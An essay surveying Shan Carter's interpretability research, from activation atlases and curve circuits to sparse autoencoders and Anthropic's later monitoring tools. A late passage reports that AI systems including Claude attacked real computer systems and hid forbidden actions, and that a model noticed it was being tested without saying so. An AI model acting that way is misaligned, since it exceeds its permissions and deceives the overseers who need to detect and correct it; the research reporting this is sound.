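Colin and colleagues used dictionary learning, a way of separating the signals mixed together in a layer, to find features in six newer image networks. Participants saw a feature visualization, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active. They then clicked where they expected it to appear in a new photograph, rather than choosing between two options. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score was 86 for a conventional classifier and between 71 and 80 for four more general models of similar size. In a related task, people were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest location score, which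 shows that people can feel they understand a network better than they do. Participants saw all three kinds of evidence together, so the study doesn't show how much the feature visualizations contributed.

Better pictures may still help. *VITAL* (2025) introduced a new way of making them and compared it with MACO, the method Colin and colleagues used, in a test with 58 people. When participants described a picture in their own words, the median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher with the new method.

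### Can the pictures mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything while barely changing how it handles photographs. This matters to anyone auditing someone else's network. The researchers then looked for a similar problem in an ordinary InceptionV1.

A good feature visualization of "cat" should activate roughly the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of cats do. The researchers measured this similarity at each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an airplane. Feature visualizations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. This result may not apply in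 the same way to the pictures in an atlas, because the test used pictures of the final classes, and an atlas picture has to match a whole activation vector in its own layer.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the method has a mathematical limit. The inputs that excite a neuron most and least reveal little about how it responds to anything in between. For example, two neurons might each take a single number from 0 to 1, responding with 0 to an input of 0 and with 1 to an input of 1. If one stays at 0 until the input is almost 1, and the other jumps to 1 when the input is barely above 0, then at 0.5 the first responds with 0 and the second with 1. Guessing halfway between a neuron's lowest and highest responses is never wrong by more than half the range, and they proved that no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general.

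This result covers the worst case. Real neurons must often be more predictable, since Borowski's participants did much better than chance. Still, a convincing picture doesn't prove what a neuron does. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network and other methods to confirm what the visualizations suggest. Carter and colleagues did roughly this with the baseball, when they saw something odd in the atlas and then tested it on photographs.

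In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), Gustav, Wolf and colleagues tested atlases on experts. They made atlases for a network that classifies microscope images of tissue, and asked four pathologists to say what each cell of the atlas showed. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For nine types of tissue, agreement was 0.58, compared with 0.75 on real images. For an atlas of five cancers sorted into broad groups, it was 0.82. With eleven cancers, it fell to 0.37 for broad groups and 0.11 for exact types.

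The pathologists also found the finer distinctions harder on real images, so the atlas does not fully explain the difficulty. Even when specialists agree closely on what a picture shows, the network may not base its decisions on it. Gustav and colleagues treat the pictures as exploratory summaries.

### Painting with a network's concepts

Carter and colleagues also hoped that people would use atlases to find and make images. They described an atlas as a machine-learned alphabet, and suggested that people could search large image collections by choosing cells from it, since many visual qualities are hard to put into words. They also imagined the atlas as a palette, where a person could dip a brush into a "tree" cell and paint with it, and a program would produce a matching image. Carter's essay with Nielsen had called for this kind of tool.

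The palette now exists, though it uses networks that generate images rather than a classifier like InceptionV1. In 2024, *Case study interpreting manipulating and controlling CLIP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had a live demo that let people adjust an image by changing groups of features. In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues found features inside an image generator, and their public demo lets people paint these features onto a picture.

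*Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, built on that research with a fuller tool, Paint With Ember. The post's first author, Nick Cammarata, had worked with Carter on *Zoom In*. The tool divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. When someone paints a concept onto some patches, the program changes the generator's activations there, and the generator draws a new image. People can also drag a concept elsewhere or adjust the features that make it up. A feature for fighting, painted between two animals, makes them face each other and bare their teeth.

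The company's map of the generator's 10,240 features looks much like an activation atlas. UMAP arranges a small picture of each feature. Some features represent only a position, such as the corners of the image, and their pictures are often meaningless or misleading.

Unlike an atlas, Paint With Ember lets people recombine a network's features. Goodfire groups these features with the same mathematical technique that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used to group neurons, and credits that paper for the idea. No single feature represented a whole cat's head, but painting with a blend of features produced one. Painting with only the strongest feature in the blend produced a different creature.

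## What did Carter contribute to the study of circuits and of language models?

An activation atlas shows what a layer responds to, but not how the network computes those responses. *Zoom In*, published in Distill in March 2020, proposed studying individual neurons and the weights between them to find out. Carter was one of its six authors. According to the paper's contribution note, Olah wrote most of the text, while Carter, Michael Petrov, Ludwig Schubert and Nick Cammarata built the software tools that made the research possible. The essay's arguments are best read as Olah's, though Cammarata helped frame them.

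### Three claims and a curve

The essay makes three claims, which it calls speculative. Features are the basic units of a neural network, and people can understand them. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. And similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks.

Its main example is the curve detector. Some neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. A curve detector gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a five-by-five grid of weights. When the earlier and later neurons detect the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid trace a curve, so the later neuron responds most when the earlier one detects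 a piece of curve at each point along that arc. The weights from detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the arc, so a curve facing the opposite way lowers the response.

Besides using feature visualizations, Olah and colleagues tested the curve detectors on artificial curves. Each detector responded only to curves near its expected orientation, and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph that excited one detector, its response faded and the next detector in the family began to respond. They also checked which neurons in later layers used the curve detectors, and found some that detect circles and spirals.

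The most demanding test was to build the circuit by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used what they had learned from the trained circuit to set the weights of an artificial one. Its neurons responded much like InceptionV1's across a range of curve sizes and orientations, which would be unlikely if their account of the algorithm were badly mistaken. The copy is only approximate, though, and *Zoom In* concedes that the real detectors have many small weights nobody has explained and might also respond to something else in rare cases.

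More complicated features also had readable circuits. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, then combines the pathways in neurons that respond to both orientations. The researchers also found features they had not expected. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond to fine detail on one side and smooth blur on the other, which helps to locate the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. Olah and colleagues suggest that this may be a small case of a network teaching people a new abstraction, as Carter and Nielsen had hoped networks would.

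The evidence for the third claim was much weaker, and they called it "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Both are simple features from early layers, so finding them in several networks is little evidence about whether dog-head circuits recur. If the same features form across networks, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of them. Otherwise, they would have to study a few important models from scratch and hope that companies stop replacing those models every year.

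### The argument from the microscope

Much of this research consists of looking at pictures and describing them, and *Zoom In* defends this method with an example from the history of microscopy. Microscopes had existed for around fifty years without becoming important to science when Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result that relied on no measurement or benchmark, and it led to a new science.

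This shows that observation can start a science, but it is a single case, chosen because it worked. The essay itself notes that Theodor Schwann, who helped found cell theory in 1839, also made the completely wrong claim that cells form much as crystals do. A feature visualization is also less direct than the view through a lens, because a program constructs it. Geirhos and colleagues later showed that such pictures can be badly misleading.

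Olah and colleagues reply that claims about a circuit can be tested, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. For example, if a curve detector depends on an arc of positive weights, setting those weights to zero should remove most of its response to curves. A researcher misled by a picture would predict the wrong result.

That answers the objection for any circuit someone has tested in this way, but it supports only small claims. Knowing how a network detects a curve does not explain why it classifies a whale as a shark. The essay expressed hope that researchers could eventually break statements about a whole model into statements about circuits. Distill invited short articles toward that goal in its Circuits thread, which aimed to go through InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons one by one.

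Carter co-wrote several of the thread's articles, and ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists him as an author of *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). According to the note in *Curve Circuits*, which gives the most detail about his work, Cammarata designed many of the diagrams with help from Carter and Olah. Carter helped in particular with the one showing how families of early neurons lead up to the curve detectors.

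### Neurons with several jobs

Polysemantic neurons were the main obstacle to this program. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another neuron with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, so nobody can interpret it as any one of them.

*Zoom In* described a neuron in one layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves space. A layer with n neurons can fit only n directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly so. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, the network can store both in the same neurons and still tell them apart.

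If that is right, the features are still there, but as directions that no single neuron matches. Dictionary learning tries to recover them. It approximates each activation vector x as a sum of feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by an amount f that is never negative:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here b is a fixed offset. A small separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns the directions and the amounts by reducing this quantity over many activation vectors:

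(error in reconstructing x)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term penalizes explanations that use a lot of features, and λ sets how heavily. (This version assumes every direction has length 1.) Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions: cat (1, 0), boat (0, 1) and car (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is polysemantic, because both cats and cars excite it. The activation vector (3, 4) could mean three units of cat and four of boat, or five units of car. Both reconstruct it exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so the method selects the car. The program learns its directions without labels, and people have to work out afterwards what each one means.

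### From one layer to Claude

Carter's later work at Anthropic applied this method to language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of a text. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted many interpretable features from a very small, one-layer language model. Carter was one of the paper's 24 authors, but not one of the five marked as core contributors.

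The paper came with an interactive browser for its features, which does for text roughly what the atlas did for photographs. Choosing a feature shows passages that activate it, ordered from strongest to weakest, and the words it makes more or less likely to come next. A researcher might decide from the top examples that a feature responds to Hebrew, then scroll down to check whether that is still true when the feature is barely active. This partly answers Geirhos's objection to judging a neuron by its extreme activations.

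The team soon applied the method to larger models. In the January 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, they described features in an eight-layer model. Some responded to single words in particular settings, and others to more abstract ideas, such as causes of death or conflict between people. In models with billions of parameters, the team found features that responded to the same concept in many languages, including one for the idea of uniqueness.

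In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and announced that it had identified how the model represents millions of concepts. It called this the first detailed look inside a modern commercial language model. In the experiment that gave VentureBeat its headline, researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude described itself as the bridge. This technique, called feature steering, works much like Carter and Nielsen's bolding slider. Unlike a list of passages that activate a feature, steering gives evidence that the feature affects what the model writes.

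In the April 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Jack Lindsey, a researcher on the team, tested more broadly whether features are the units a model uses, which one striking example can't establish. He took a four-layer model, removed or doubled one feature at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Changing a feature generally did more damage than other changes of similar size, so the model's later calculations seem to depend on features more than chance would explain. He called the results preliminary.

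The January notes also describe less encouraging results from dictionary learning on very small networks that read handwritten digits. Many features were easy to interpret, and each matched one way of drawing a digit. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the network used these templates or the method had just grouped similar drawings. They had hoped the error would abruptly stop falling at some number of features, which would suggest they had found them all, but it never did. They reported the same uncertainty in their work on language models.

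### Carter's role at Anthropic

By 2024 Carter was helping to run this research as well as contributing to it. He was listed second of five authors, after Olah, on a January note that set the interpretability team's priorities for the coming months. The same five people signed an April note about hiring, when the team had 17 members, ten of them hired during 2023. They estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in the field worldwide. Setting priorities and recruiting are a manager's work, though neither note gives his title or separates his contribution from the others'.

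Carter has said very little in public about the risks of AI, and his published arguments are about understanding and tools for thought. Anthropic presents interpretability as a way to make AI safer, and his choice to work there suggests some sympathy with that aim, but it doesn't show how serious he thinks the dangers are or which ones worry him.

### Was the knot ever there?

Cammarata, one of Carter's co-authors, now thinks that the case for dictionary learning began with a mistake. His long, informal 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, returns to a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be hidden among dog neurons. He and Olah found the circuit in 2019, and it was the only such example he ever saw. Superposition requires later neurons to read the hidden combination back out, but Cammarata now reports that none of them do.

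Carter blames the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 on flaws in its design and on weak tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons cover broader categories rather than combining unrelated things, so one neuron responds to many kinds of car.

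Cammarata's figures for language models differ just as much from the old ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* scored neurons for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. In early audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative responses as separate cases. He estimates that about 90 percent of the cases he examined have one main function, and another 7 percent or so have two related functions. A second function that looks unrelated often developed from the first. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

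If he is right, researchers can go back to studying neurons directly, as *Zoom In* proposed. He acknowledges that his numbers depend heavily on what counts as "one job" and on how many weak responses are included. People can easily find a connection between two triggers after seeing both, so the claim that offshoots are related needs a test in which someone predicts the offshoots before seeing them. The result on the improved InceptionV1 is harder to dismiss, because anyone can check it by browsing the model's neurons.

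testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside the large companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs. The reply also recalled why people wanted interpretability in the first place, which was to explain and anticipate harmful behavior in situations nobody had foreseen. A label that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it there.

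### Reading a model's activity as text

Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, and the need for partial answers had become urgent. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people catch less by reading it.

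Google DeepMind's team had changed direction in a similar way a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could solve directly and measure progress on. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues from many laboratories had already concluded in their January 2025 review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the field's methods needed conceptual and practical improvement.

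Lindsey reports more success with translating a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to do this. The first writes a description of an activation vector, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards a close match, so the description has to carry information about the vector. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not say so.

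The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. A fluent sentence can mislead as easily as a striking picture, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Tools of this kind are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

This is a mixed development for people who explore networks by eye. Reading a sentence is quicker than searching a map of features, and AI agents can do the reading too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those agents did better than agents using other methods. An investigator who sees only the agents' conclusions has outsourced the examination of the model, in Carter and Nielsen's sense.

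Researchers still build visual tools, however. Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, a podcast episode with Anthropic's Emmanuel Ameisen, marked the release of tools that let anyone trace circuits on Neuronpedia, a public website. For instance, a trace can show a feature for Texas becoming active after a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and before it answers "Austin". Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates* announced an improved way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations, with an interactive demo on Neuronpedia.

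Unlike pictures, written descriptions are also limited by the words people already have. Nobody had a name for a high-low frequency detector until researchers looked at one and worked out what it did.
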